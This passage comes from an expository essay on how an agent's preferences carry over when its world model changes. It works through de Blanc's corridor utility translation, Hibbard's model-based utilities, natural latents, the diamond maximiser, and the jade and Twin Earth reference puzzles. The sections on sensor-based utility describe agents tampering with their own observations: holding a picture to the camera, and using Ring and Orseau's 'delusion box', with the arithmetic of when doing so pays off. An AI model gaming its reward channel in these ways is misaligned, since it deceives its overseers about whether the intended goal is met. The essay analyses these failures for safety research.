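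Karni and Vierø could treat "soup with turmeric" as a new consequence, so that her old ranking of soup below fish survives for soup without turmeric. But this assumes that her old preference was about soup without turmeric, when she had never distinguished it from soup with turmeric. It would be just as natural to say that she had ranked soup in general below fish and was wrong to. Cadilhac and colleagues take this second view. In their account, she gives up the general preference but changes as little else as consistency allows, so she still prefers fish when there is no turmeric in the house.

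## A corridor longer than expected: translating a utility function

The woman who discovered turmeric added only one distinction to her picture of the world, but other discoveries replace much of the picture. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) imagines an artificial agent that believes in classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function depends on the temperature, and therefore on the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new world model may contain no atoms, leaving its utility function with nothing to apply to.

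He calls this an ontological crisis, using "ontology" to mean a world model. The agent cannot plan until it finds a way to apply its old goal to the new model. According to the online reference entry *ontological crisis*, a very capable AI that kept using its old goals could in the worst case threaten humanity's survival, while one that could no longer understand the world would be harmless.

De Blanc proposes translating the utility function before the agent is switched on. Programmers would write down utilities for one model they understand, and a program would translate these into utilities for every other model the agent might adopt. He tries the idea on a very small example.

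### Two models of a corridor

The example uses models with a limited number of states, which the agent never observes directly. At each step the agent acts, and the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The agent then receives an observation whose probability depends only on the new state. Specifying a model requires a table of transition probabilities for each action and a table with the probability of each observation in each state.

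The agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to go past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Standing at the right end has utility 1, and anywhere else has utility 0. Then the agent learns that the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc thinks the agent should go to the right end of the longer corridor. He says one could, with some stretching, defend stopping one step short, in the fourth cell, because the corridor is longer than the agent expected. Any other answer seems wrong to him.

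### Choosing a map by prediction

The translation relies on a map, φ, from new states to old ones. For each new state, φ gives a probability for each old state, so a new state can correspond partly to one old state and partly to another. If U₀ is the old utility function, the utility of a new state n is

U₁(n) = φ(1 | n) × U₀(1) + φ(2 | n) × U₀(2) + …

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on how the two models work, whatever names the programmers gave the states. If the models are the same apart from those names, φ should match each state with its counterpart, and if they are nearly the same, φ should come close to doing so.

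To find such a map, he adds a second one from old states to new, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. He then asks how well each model can simulate the other. To predict the effect of a move in the new corridor with the old model, the agent translates its present state into old terms, applies the move there, and translates the result back. This prediction should match the new model's own. The same should hold in the other direction, and the agent should also be able to use the maps to predict each model's observations from the other.

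Write Tˣ for the table of transitions under action x, A for the table of observations, and a subscript 0 or 1 for the old or new model. The best pair of maps has the smallest total of

- D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) for each action x, plus D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ)
- D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) for each action x, plus D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. It is zero when the prediction is exact. When one result is certain, D is minus the logarithm of that result's predicted probability, so it is infinite if that probability is zero.

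De Blanc's program began with random maps and made small improvements until it could find no more. It ended at different solutions on different runs, and the best of ten runs produced this map:

| | New cell 1 (left end) | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 (right end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
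| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends correspond because of what the agent sees there. In new cell 5 it is certain to see the right end, and old cell 4 is the only old state for which the old model predicts this. The map can't match new cell 4, one step short of the end, with old cell 4, because the old model would then predict that the agent sees the right end from a cell where it never does, and the penalty would be infinite.

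New cell 3 has no counterpart in the old corridor, so the map splits it almost evenly between old cells 2 and 3, and predictions that start there are poor. Suppose the agent moves right from new cell 3 to new cell 4. In old terms, it starts in cell 2 or 3 with roughly equal probability and ends in cell 3 or 4. The second map sends old cell 4 to new cell 5, and sends old cell 3 to new cell 4 with probability 0.715 and to new cell 3 with probability 0.283. The old model therefore predicts new cell 5 with 50 per cent probability, cell 4 with 36 per cent and cell 3 with 14 per cent. No pair of maps could make every prediction exact, because the two corridors differ in length.

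### The translated utilities

With the original goal, the new utilities are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the right end keeps its value and the agent walks to it. Now suppose that the agent had valued the four old cells at 0, 1, 2 and 3. The middle cell of the new corridor gets

0.503 × 1 + 0.496 × 2 = 1.495,

and the five cells are worth 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3.

This method extends the inheritance rule by adding a way to value a state that falls between two old descriptions. Wherever the map matches a new state with a single old one, as it does for four of the five cells, the new state still gets the old state's utility. For example, if the forager's old model had a single state for eating a brown mushroom and her new model has one for each species, both new states would get a utility of 10.

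The averaging equation derives the utility of a coarse description from the utilities of finer ones. The average here runs in the opposite direction, and the two can disagree. If we read φ⁻¹ as the chance of being in each new cell given an old description, old cell 2 is new cell 2 with probability 0.715, new cell 3 with probability 0.270, and new cell 1 otherwise. The average utility of these is 1.12, but the agent had valued old cell 2 at 1. An average of old utilities also cannot fall outside their range. If the forager's old model contained nothing worse than bread, at 6, no translation could give the harmful species a utility of −8.

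The graded utilities show how much we assume about the agent's reasons when we use the map. Every step to the right was worth 1 in the old corridor, but in the new one the steps are worth 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. If the agent wanted to get away from a draughty door at the left end, with each step worth 1, the new utilities should be 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. If it cared about what fraction of the corridor it had covered, they should be 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3. All of these agree with the old utilities in the old corridor, but they can lead to different choices in the new one. If the agent must choose between cell 2 for certain and a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of the right end and otherwise the left end, the translated utilities favour cell 2, which is worth 1 against 0.9 for the gamble. An agent that dislikes the draught takes the gamble, which is worth 1.2 to it against 1 for cell 2. An agent that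 cares about the fraction also takes the gamble, which is worth 0.9 to it against 0.75.

### What predictive fit leaves out

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He leaves open what to do when an agent's sensors or motors change, or when a model has continuous quantities or steps of a different length.

Even with unlimited computing power, a deeper difficulty would remain, because two states can behave alike but differ in value. Suppose the agent wants to stand at the right end to keep a sick man company through the wall. It then learns that the room behind the wall is sometimes empty, and that it would see and hear the same things either way. Its new model has two versions of the right end, one with the man in the room and one without. The right end in the old model predicts the agent's observations equally well in both cases, so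 both versions get a utility of 1, although the agent has reason to want only the one with the man there. The chess player has a similar problem if a game her opponent let her win looks just like one she earned.

The method can serve the forager better if her old model had a state for being ill. Eating either species has the same translated utility at the time, but eating the harmful one leads to a state that matches the old state of illness, so she will avoid it if she considers later states when choosing. A map based on prediction can therefore capture a difference in value when that difference eventually affects something that already had a utility in her old model.

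Errors in a large map are also unlikely to cancel out, because an agent looks for the state with the highest utility. If the map wrongly matches one strange state in a million with the right end of the corridor, and that state is easier to reach than the actual right end, the agent will go there.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues that these toy models hide the real difficulty. He imagines a diamond-making agent that has only encountered carbon-12, the common form of carbon, and then acquires some carbon-13, whose atoms are slightly heavier. Everything the agent has learned is consistent both with carbon-13 diamonds being as good as carbon-12 ones and with their being worthless. Armstrong concludes that the question of their value has no answer as it stands, and that any method that produces one relies on an extra, unstated assumption.

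A richer example would give the agent more to base its decision on. If it makes diamonds for wedding rings, it can ask whether carbon-13 is good enough for a ring. If it also values beauty or purity, it can extend its goal in the way that fits those values better, though Armstrong thinks this provides only some guidance. The agent or its designer may also have preferences about how its preferences should extend to new cases. In Armstrong's view, the problem is about values and has no formal solution, so designers have to work out how they would want the agent to behave and build that in.

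The graded corridor supports him, since three ways of extending the utilities fit the old ones equally well, and which is correct depends on the reason behind the old ones. But when the only goal is to stand at the right end, almost anyone would send the agent to the new right end, and the map gives that answer without any information about the agent's reasons. Predictive fit seems a sensible default when nothing else is available, but it should give way to any information about why the agent wanted the old outcome. When the reason is a further goal, as with the wedding rings, the agent can recompute its utilities from that goal.

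People also go through ontological crises, and de Blanc suggests studying how they cope. Students who learn quantum mechanics do not usually change their taste in art. A woman who has based many of her values on ancestor worship has a harder time if she stops believing that her ancestors are still around. She could abandon those values, keep them without the justification, reinterpret "making the ancestors happy" as something more abstract, or keep most of them and revise the few that the belief had distorted. Each response fits her old preferences, and she cannot choose among them by checking how well her old and new beliefs predict each other's observations.

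### An agent that keeps its old description

A commenter in a discussion of such crises raised a different objection. If programmers state an agent's starting probabilities and its utility function in the same terms, every hypothesis the agent can consider is also in those terms, so it never abandons them and has nothing to translate. It either becomes more and more confused or finds a way to explain new observations in the old terms.

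Both can happen in the corridor. An agent that can only consider four-cell corridors will find that crossing takes four moves instead of three, and it may decide that each move has a one in four chance of failing. It will then keep being surprised, because exactly one move fails every time it walks straight across. If it can also consider hidden mechanisms, it may conclude that something makes the passage between cells 2 and 3 take two moves. That hypothesis makes all the same predictions as the five-cell model but doesn't add a fifth cell. The right end keeps its utility, and the agent ends up where its programmers wanted it.

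De Blanc's agent switches explicitly from one model to another, so this objection concerns which agents need his method, not the method itself. A fixed vocabulary also doesn't guarantee a good result. As the commenter points out, the utility function still applies, but it may no longer correspond to the world as its designers intended. In the corridor it does correspond, because "the right end" refers to the same place whether the agent believes there are four cells or five.

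### Attaching utility to sensor readings

The agent could avoid translation if its utility depended only on what it observes. Suppose seeing the right end is worth 1 and seeing anything else is worth 0. Both models have the same possible observations, so discovering a fifth cell doesn't change this utility function. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, works this way and tries to maximise the numbers it receives through a reward channel. Halpern and colleagues get similar stability by including utility as a variable in every causal model their agent considers.

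De Blanc rejects this solution because people build agents to change the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and it comes from a system that the agent may try to manipulate. The corridor agent could get the same utility by holding a picture of the right end in front of its camera.

Ring and Orseau made this worry more precise with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its observations with any others it likes. Suppose the highest possible reward is 1 per step, and that an agent expects an average of 0.8 if it does not use the box. If P is its probability that the box exists, using the box is worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most 0.8 × P + (1 − P). Using the box is therefore the better choice once P exceeds about 0.83. An agent that explores its surroundings can become almost certain that the box exists, and it will then choose the illusion.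 Ring and Orseau argued that the same is true of agents that seek a goal defined by observations and of agents that seek to predict their observations correctly. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) sets out to answer their work.

Hibbard's remedy computes utility in two stages. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations. It then calculates utility from the states of that model, averaging over them when it is unsure which is the real one:

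u(h) = P(z₁ | h) × u(h, z₁) + P(z₂ | h) × u(h, z₂) + …

Here h is the history of actions and observations, and each z is a possible history of the model's hidden states. Hibbard compares this with his concern for his dogs. He cannot see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges how happy they are from that belief.

In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent can see a switch that keeps its position for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next position. While it watches the switch, it predicts three of every four positions with certainty and guesses the other correctly half the time, for an average utility of 0.875. It could set its own observations instead, but it would then lose track of the switch and average 0.5, so it keeps watching. In another example, the agent has to match a variable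 that it never observes directly and can only infer from two others. Hibbard proves that this agent will not alter its observations either, because its guesses about the hidden variable would become less accurate.

Hibbard shows this result in examples but does not prove it for a broad class of agents. The agents protect their observations only because they need the information. As he notes, an agent that had learned an accurate model of a fully predictable environment would no longer value further observations, though it would still have no reason to deceive itself.

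An agent of this kind must have a utility function before it has a model, so its designers have to describe what they want in advance and leave the agent to find it in the model it learns. Hibbard calls these descriptions specifications. Given the specification "John Smith is healthy", the agent has to learn which parts of its model represent John Smith and his health. Hibbard admits that a specification may match nothing in the learned model, or more than one thing. The agent may then fail, or keep learning in case it finds a match. He expects the approach to work in the physical world, where designers know enough to write good specifications, but not in arbitrary environments.

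In the longer corridor, the agent's target depends on how the designers worded the goal. "The cell from which I see the right end" matches old cell 4 and new cell 5, so the agent needs no map. "The fourth cell from the left" matches the same old cell but sends the agent one step short of the new end. "The cell three steps from the left end from which I see the right end" matches nothing in the new corridor. While the designers believed the corridor had four cells, they could have used any of these descriptions and would have had no reason to prefer one.

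Hibbard also proves, under some standard assumptions, that an agent will not choose to change its utility function, because it judges every change by the function it has now. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that an AI that came to understand itself might still abandon the goals we gave it. Our genes shaped us for reproduction, yet people who understand this use contraceptives because they feel no loyalty to that goal. The analogy seems weak against Hibbard's proof, since reproduction was never the standard by which people judged their choices. But the proof guarantees only that the agent keeps its specifications. As Hibbard accepts, what they match may change as the agent learns, and the agent can then pursue something different without changing its utility function.

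### Concepts that carry over

It would help to know in advance which concepts a future model must contain. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variable must account for everything that connects the two parts, so that once the variable is known, learning about one part gives no further information about the other. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the first agent's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the second agent's, whichever such variable the second agent uses, if and only if the first agent could also work out her variable from either part alone.

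Temperature is a good example. In a container of gas at equilibrium, you can determine the temperature almost exactly from any sizeable chunk. Once you know the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk gives you almost no information about the detailed state of a distant one.

Suppose a new theory explains the connection between two chunks with some other variable. Everything the chunks have in common must pass through that variable, and each chunk reveals the temperature, so the variable must determine the temperature. The condition is therefore enough. It is also necessary, because the new theory could use the complete state of either chunk as its variable. If the old concept has to be a function of whatever variable the new theory uses, it must be possible to work out the concept from each chunk separately.

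The result still holds approximately when its conditions hold only approximately. In one example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes which side came up more often in each batch. It is usually the same side in both. The theorem implies that anyone who knew the bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often, compared with 1 bit for a single fair toss.

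This can help the agent that wanted to control a temperature but whose new model no longer contains the atoms of its old one. If its utility depends on the temperature itself, and quantum physics explains the same observations, the agent can recover the temperature from the new model and continue as before. The programmers' mistake was to define the temperature in terms of one theory.

The guarantee requires the two models to agree about the relevant observations, but the four-cell and five-cell models disagree about how long it takes to cross the corridor. The agents must also agree on how to divide the world into the two parts. And much of what people value leaves too few traces to meet the condition. For example, whether an opponent let the chess player win may be recorded only in the opponent's memory, so nobody could work it out separately from two different parts of the world. Even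 when a concept carries over, the theorem does not show whether the agent should value it as much as before.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) also uses a translation, but to learn what a person values from her ratings of an AI's behaviour. It starts from an experiment in which people rated videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to be grasping it, and people rated it highly. A system that took the ratings at face value would learn that people liked to see a hand in front of a ball. Given a model of what they believed they were seeing, it could attribute the high ratings to grasping instead.

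In this theory, a person values an outcome by multiplying the value she gives each feature by how strongly that feature is present, then adding up the results. Her ratings follow the same rule, except that they depend on how strongly she believes each feature is present. An observer who knew her beliefs could infer her values from her ratings, but not always completely. If she only sees grasping and lifting together and rates the pair at 2, the observer cannot tell whether grasping is worth 2, 1 or 0. Similarly, the forager's single figure of 10 did not determine the separate values of her two species.

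Nobody has a list of the features that people use. Lang and Forré show that a richer model can replace a person's own if a linear translation maps its features to hers and fits her beliefs about what she observes. Like de Blanc's map, this translation goes from the richer description to the one that has values attached, but it must fit the person's beliefs, whereas de Blanc's only has to predict transitions and observations. Lang and Forré tentatively suggest that large AI models might supply rich enough features. The approach assumes that the person already assigns values to her own features, and it cannot supply a value for a distinction that none of them captures.

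The 2026 conference paper *Constituting What Counts* doubts that an AI should be looking for a single correct description. It argues that people and AI systems each build a picture of the world from their own situation, and that these pictures do not automatically match. It therefore recommends that designers connect the two, so that what people care about continues to constrain what the AI reasons about. This is close to Armstrong's view that the right translation depends on what people want.

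### The diamond maximiser

The diamond maximiser is a thought experiment about a goal that seems too simple to need such a meeting point. An agent with unlimited computing power is supposed to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* warns that an AI might find a goal such as maximising the meaningfulness of human life undefined, but diamond seems to be exactly definable as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms.

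Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. In the agent's world model, an atom is a basic object with a type number, and carbon is type 6. The utility function counts type-6 objects bonded to four other type-6 objects. Then experiments reveal that atoms have nuclei, which consist of protons and neutrons and obey quantum physics.

An agent that can only consider worlds made of basic atoms is like the agent that could only consider four cells. The simplest remaining explanation for its observations may be that an enormous computer, built from basic atoms, simulates quantum physics and sends the results to its camera. The utility function then counts the diamonds outside this imaginary computer, and it is hard to guess what the agent would do to increase their number.

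Now suppose the agent can consider nuclear physics, but its utility function returns 0 there because nuclear physics contains no type-6 objects. The agent comes to think there is only a one-in-a-million chance that the world consists of basic atoms. One plan would make a billion diamonds if nuclear physics is true and none otherwise. Another would make a single diamond if atoms are basic and none otherwise. The first plan has an expected utility of 0 and the second one millionth, so the agent chooses the second, as if it were certain that atoms are basic.

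The programmers would want the agent to count atoms with six protons in the nucleus as carbon. A map chosen by predictive fit might well do this, because such atoms form the bonds that the old model predicted for type 6. But carbon nuclei can have six, seven or eight neutrons, and the old model did not distinguish these. These isotopes form the same chemical bonds, so the map would probably classify them all as carbon. An agent that wanted diamonds for their purity might object, and the original definition does not settle whether it would be right to.

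People face the same problem with more at stake. Someone who has only encountered human beings and things like stones can easily sort the world into persons and non-persons. Then she learns about chimpanzees, which can plan and empathise but have smaller frontal cortexes than humans and no human-like language. She now has to work out how her preference for the welfare of persons applies to minds with only some of a person's abilities. She can learn which abilities chimpanzees have by studying them, but she must still decide how much each one matters.

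An agent might cope better with a change in its theory of what diamond is made of if it had a separate, general concept of diamond as the hard, sparkling stuff it had already encountered. It could then look for whatever that stuff had turned out to be, provided the word "diamond" still referred to the same thing after the discovery. It could also ask its programmers about doubtful cases, such as heavier isotopes of carbon. But if its old model described programmers as objects made of basic carbon atoms, it may be as unable to find them as it is to find diamonds.

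## Jade: one word for two minerals

An agent that looks for whatever diamond has turned out to be relies on the word "diamond" referring to one kind of thing. The word "jade" failed this condition in 1863, when the French chemist Alexis Damour showed that stones sold as jade were two different minerals. Anyone who preferred jade to other stones could then ask which mineral she had preferred.

*Broken Bangle* (Liu, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) traces the history of the word. Jade businesses sponsored the book, which campaigns to change the names jewellers use, but the basic chemistry does not depend on the campaign. In the 1840s Damour analysed a milky white piece of jade cut in India. It was a silicate of calcium and magnesium, which mineralogists now call nephrite. In 1860 French soldiers looted the Summer Palace outside Beijing, and bright green jade began to reach Paris. Damour wondered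 whether it differed from the white stone in more than colour. It was a silicate of sodium and aluminium, and he named it jadeite.

The Chinese already knew that the stones were different. They had prized the white stone from the rivers near Hetian for some 3,000 years, but regular trade in the green stone from Burma began only in the late eighteenth century. They called the green stone fei cui, or kingfisher jade. Both stones also belong to a much wider category, yù, which includes agate, turquoise and lapis lazuli, so a Chinese dealer who tells a tourist that a piece of agate is jade may be mistranslating yù rather than trying to cheat.

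The European word comes from sixteenth-century Spaniards who saw people in Mexico and Central America wearing green beads. The Spaniards believed that the beads cured kidney disease and called the material *piedra de la yjada*, "stone of the loins". This became "jade", and a Latin version of the phrase became "nephrite". The beads were the same mineral as the green stone from Burma, so the name "nephrite", which refers to the kidneys, ended up on the wrong mineral.

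Suppose a collector in Paris gives a jade bangle a utility of 8 and a marble one a utility of 6. After reading Damour, she has to work out whether she prefers both minerals to marble, or only one.

### What the old word referred to

In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used a thought experiment about water to argue against the obvious view that a word applies to whatever fits the description speakers have in mind. On that view, the answer would depend on what she had meant by "jade", which might be "a tough, translucent stone, often green".

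Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, identical to ours except that the liquid in its rivers and lakes is not H₂O but a compound with a long chemical formula, which he shortened to XYZ. It tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750 nobody on either planet knows enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Oscar lives on Earth, and his double on Twin Earth has exactly the same thoughts and feelings. Both use the word "water" and connect it with the same description. But Putnam held that Oscar's word refers to H₂O and his double's to XYZ, because each man means the liquid around him and anything of the same nature. If a traveller gave Oscar a glass of XYZ, Oscar would call it water and be wrong. So what speakers have in their heads does not determine what their words refer to.

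Putnam thought that a word for a kind of stuff can pick out more than one hidden structure. If H₂O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, he thought, we would say there are two kinds of water. His real-world example was jade. He wrote that the Chinese did not recognise a difference between the two minerals. The history of fei cui contradicts this, but he was right that one word can cover two structures.

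Philosophers often credit this theory jointly to Putnam and Saul Kripke. Hacking (2007), in *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names Is Not the Same*, argues that the two men held different views, and jade is a case where the difference could matter. Kripke emphasised a chain of speakers that leads back to the first use of a name. The chain for "jade" leads back through the Spanish phrase to Mexican beads made of jadeite, so it would seem that the white Chinese stone had never been jade. (Kripke said he was offering a better picture, not an exact theory, so he need not accept this result.) Putnam emphasised the samples around the speaker, and by 1862 a Parisian's samples could have included both minerals.

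Even samples don't settle what "jade" refers to, because any piece of jade is also a sample of a colour, a texture and a rock. Putnam replied that two samples are the same stuff if they agree in their important properties, and that importance depends on our interests. Hacking reports that Putnam later asked whether a piece of iron made of a single isotope is the same substance as ordinary iron, which is a mixture of isotopes. Putnam answered that it might depend on our interests, and called this "the sort of talk Kripke hates".

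Joseph LaPorte, who studied the history of jade for a 2004 book, thinks that ordinary words for natural kinds are often vague before scientists investigate those kinds. Speakers notice the vagueness only when they meet a new case. For example, our present use of "bed" may not settle whether the word applies to the furniture that some extraterrestrials rest on. If "jade" was vague in this way, there was no fact before 1863 about whether the word covered both minerals, and later speakers made it more precise.

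These theories disagree about what the collector's word referred to. They also make her preference depend on facts she would not have thought to consider, such as which beads a Spaniard saw three centuries earlier. It would be strange if such facts decided which bangle she should buy.

### When only the name is the same

English has another word "jade", which means a worn-out horse. The two words are homonyms, so a utility attached to one gives no information about the other. The collector values jade the stone at 8, but that is no reason for her to value a worn-out horse at 8.

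This suggests an argument against keeping her old preference. Suppose that all the jade she had ever handled was nephrite, and that by "jade" she meant that stone, whatever its nature turned out to be. Then jadeite is to her jade what XYZ is to Oscar's water. Jewellers now use the word for both stones, but she had assigned her utility only to nephrite. If she gives jadeite an 8 because it shares the name, she makes the same kind of mistake as giving the horse an 8.

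The argument shows that a shared name is not enough. But jadeite resembles nephrite in many ways that a horse does not, and she may have valued nephrite for some of them. Oscar's case is similar. If he is thirsty and the traveller hands him XYZ, he has not received water, but his wish for water was a derived preference, and XYZ satisfies the wish he derived it from. He has no reason to refuse the glass just because his word "water" does not refer to XYZ.

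Other preferences depend on a thing's underlying nature. Putnam observed that most people want a gold wedding ring to be gold and not just look like it. Few of them could tell the difference, so they rely on jewellers who can. Someone who feels this way about her ring would not have what she wanted if the metal were a perfect imitation, even if nobody ever found out. Her preference is for the metal itself, which is what the word "gold" refers to.

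A dealer who buys bangles to resell cares about what her customers will accept as jade. If they accept both minerals, she can value both at the price of jade, and Damour's analysis changes nothing for her until they hear of it. It is sensible for her to assign both minerals the same utility because they share a name, although the argument from homonyms treats this as a mistake.

The shared word "jade" gives the collector a reason to check whether her old utility covered jadeite, but the analogy does not determine what anyone should prefer. If her old utility did not cover jadeite, she has no utility for it yet, though she may still find good reasons to give it the same one.

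### When the objects are different

The comparison with words can also support keeping the preference. A preference for jade over marble is about a coarse kind, while a preference for nephrite over jadeite is about the kinds within it. Because the two preferences have different objects, the second cannot contradict the first. Similarly, someone who thinks dogs make better pets than cats can prefer spaniels to terriers without contradicting herself. On this view, Damour's discovery raises new questions for the collector but gives her no reason to give up her preference for jade.

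This is correct as far as it goes. Suppose that she expects three in four jade bangles to be nephrite, and that she decides nephrite is worth 10 to her and jadeite 2. By the averaging equation, a jade bangle whose mineral she does not know is worth

0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8.

She still prefers jade to marble, which is worth 6, and she now also prefers marble to jadeite. These preferences are consistent because "jade" in the first one means a bangle that could be either jadeite or nephrite.

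But the two levels are less independent than the argument implies. Since every jade bangle is either nephrite or jadeite, she could not prefer marble to both minerals and still prefer jade to marble. The coarse preference also becomes less useful once she can tell the minerals apart. If the jeweller labels a bangle "jadeite", she should use the value of 2 and buy the marble. The value of 8 applies only to unlabelled bangles. A reliable label would therefore be worth something to her, as a field guide was to the forager.

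The calculation also depends on what her old word covered. If "jade" covered both minerals, the new utilities must still average 8, so raising one means lowering the other. If "jade" meant only nephrite, nephrite is worth 8 and jadeite could be worth anything. If LaPorte is right that the word was vague, she may have no way to choose between these readings, and her old figure may restrict the new ones only loosely.

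Both arguments therefore leave her with the same task. She has to find out what she liked about jade.

### Preferences that rest on properties

Some theorists build this task into their account of preference. According to *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2012), the economist Kelvin Lancaster proposed in 1966 that consumers' preferences over goods depend on the goods' characteristics, and the philosopher Philip Pettit discussed a similar dependence in 1991. The paper turns this idea into a formal model of how preferences form and change.

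In their model an option has various properties, and at any time the agent attends to only some of them. They call these the motivationally salient properties, and write M for the set of them. The agent also has a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties. She weakly prefers option x to option y when

{properties in M that x has} ranks at least as high as {properties in M that y has}.

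Their example is a choice among four cakes, one for each combination of sweet or not and healthy or not. The weighing relation ranks sweet and healthy together first, then healthy alone, then sweet alone, then neither. When both properties are salient, the agent ranks the four cakes in that order. When only sweetness is salient, she prefers the sweet cakes to the others and does not care which of the sweet ones is healthy. When nothing is salient, all four are equally good to her. Her preferences among cakes change from one state to another, but the weighing relation stays the same.

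Standard theory, like Jeffrey's 1977 model, treats preferences over fully described outcomes as fixed. Dietrich and List allow them to change. For example, someone who has had gallstones may start choosing food by whether it is healthy and stop caring whether it tastes rich, even though he knew before his illness which foods were healthy and which were rich.

For jade, the model replaces the question "Do you prefer jade?" with questions about particular properties. The table gives four possible answers. The facts about the two stones come from Liu and colleagues.

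| What the collector cares about | Nephrite | Jadeite | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | White, greenish or black; white fetches the highest prices | White to bright green; emerald green fetches the highest prices | Choose by colour and ignore the mineral |
| Toughness | The toughest natural material known | Tough enough for fine carving | Prefer both to marble, with nephrite first |
| Cultural standing | Thousands of years of use in China | Recent in China, but ancient in Japan and Central America | Depends on whose culture she has in mind |
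| Mineral identity | Silicate of calcium and magnesium | Silicate of sodium and aluminium | The old preference does not say; she has to form a new one |

In the first two rows she can recompute, because she already knew she liked green or wanted a bangle that would not break, and she has now learned which stones provide it. If she wants emerald green, she will mostly buy jadeite, but nephrite of the same green would do as well. In the third row she can recompute only after making her wish more precise. The Olmecs of ancient Mexico treasured jadeite as early as 1800 BCE, so a collector who loves "the ancient sacred stone" may find she had been thinking of two traditions.

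The fourth row is different because she could not have had a view about which silicate she wanted until chemists distinguished the minerals. If she cares now, she has acquired a new preference.

She may not know which row describes her. Dietrich and List point out that two properties can belong to exactly the same options. In an election, for instance, the candidates over 50 may also be the ones with 25 years of political experience. If all the white jade in the collector's cabinet is nephrite and all the green is jadeite, she cannot tell from her past choices whether she was responding to the colour or to the mineral. She could find out by imagining a white jadeite bangle or, better, by looking at one.

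### When a new property changes the ranking

Dietrich and List defend their definition with two axioms, which also help show when a discovery should not change a preference. The first is that the agent is indifferent between two options with the same salient properties. If the collector attends only to toughness and counts both minerals simply as tough, she should be indifferent between them, because in her terms they are one option, even though a mineralogist would list two.

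Under the second axiom, making additional properties salient does not change the agent's preference between two options if neither option has any of those properties.

Suppose that only toughness is salient, so the collector likes the two kinds of jade equally and prefers both to marble. Then she reads that Confucius praised jade as a symbol of righteousness and knowledge. He lived long before any reports of fei cui in China, so she concludes that he meant stones like nephrite. Being the stone that Confucius praised is now salient for her, and she counts it as an advantage, so she comes to prefer nephrite to jadeite. Neither jadeite nor marble has this new property, so by the second axiom she must still prefer jadeite to marble. She therefore still prefers both kinds of jade to marble.

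A new property can also reverse the old preference. Suppose the jadeite bangle in the shop was looted from the Summer Palace, and she would rather have no jade than looted jade. Her weighing relation then ranks toughness alone above having neither property, and having neither above toughness combined with looting. She therefore ranks the nephrite bangle first, the marble second and the jadeite last. Her preference for jade over marble no longer holds for this piece, although the jadeite is as tough as before.

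If both options have the new property, the collector's preference between them may change or stay the same, because the model lets properties interact. For example, someone may prefer a sweet cake to a plain one, but reverse that preference when the baker covers both in syrup. The collector therefore cannot always ignore a discovery, even if it applies equally to everything she is comparing.

The model covers only choices without uncertainty and provides only rankings, so she cannot use it to value an unlabelled bangle. More seriously, it assumes that her weighing relation already ranks every combination of properties she might come to consider, including "tough and made of nephrite". Dietrich and List suggest treating this relation as a disposition, so that even before a property becomes salient, there is a way she would rank the options if it did. That seems right for toughness and looting,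 about which most people have settled attitudes, but it is less convincing for a mineral she has never heard of. She may be disposed to form a preference about silicates when she reads Damour without having had one beforehand.

What seems to be one property can also turn out to be two. Jewellers distinguish toughness (resistance to breaking) from hardness (resistance to scratching), so someone who wanted a "strong" bangle may have to choose between them. The division into two minerals has also been revised. In 1984 the gemologist Ouyang Chiu Mei found a third mineral, kosmochlor, in fei cui, and later researchers found a fourth, omphacite. Liu and colleagues explain that jadeite, kosmochlor and omphacite shade into one another as some metal atoms replace others. Some vivid green pieces that jewellers had taken for pure jadeite turned out to be mixtures, and some varieties contain more omphacite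 or kosmochlor than jadeite.

A collector who had decided in 1863 that she wanted jadeite for its own sake would now have to decide how much of it a bangle must contain, and she might be unable to find out whether it contained that much. In 2014 Franz and others suggested testing about twenty points on a stone's surface and naming it after its most abundant mineral. Liu and colleagues object that the grains can be too small and too closely mixed for such tests, and that the surface may not match the inside. A more accurate test requires sawing off a slice, and the result would apply only to that slice. Trade rules in China do not require a detailed analysis, so a dealer can sell the stone as fei cui without knowing exactly which minerals are in it. This suits buyers who care about its colour, but not those who care about its chemistry.

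### When a valued concept dissolves

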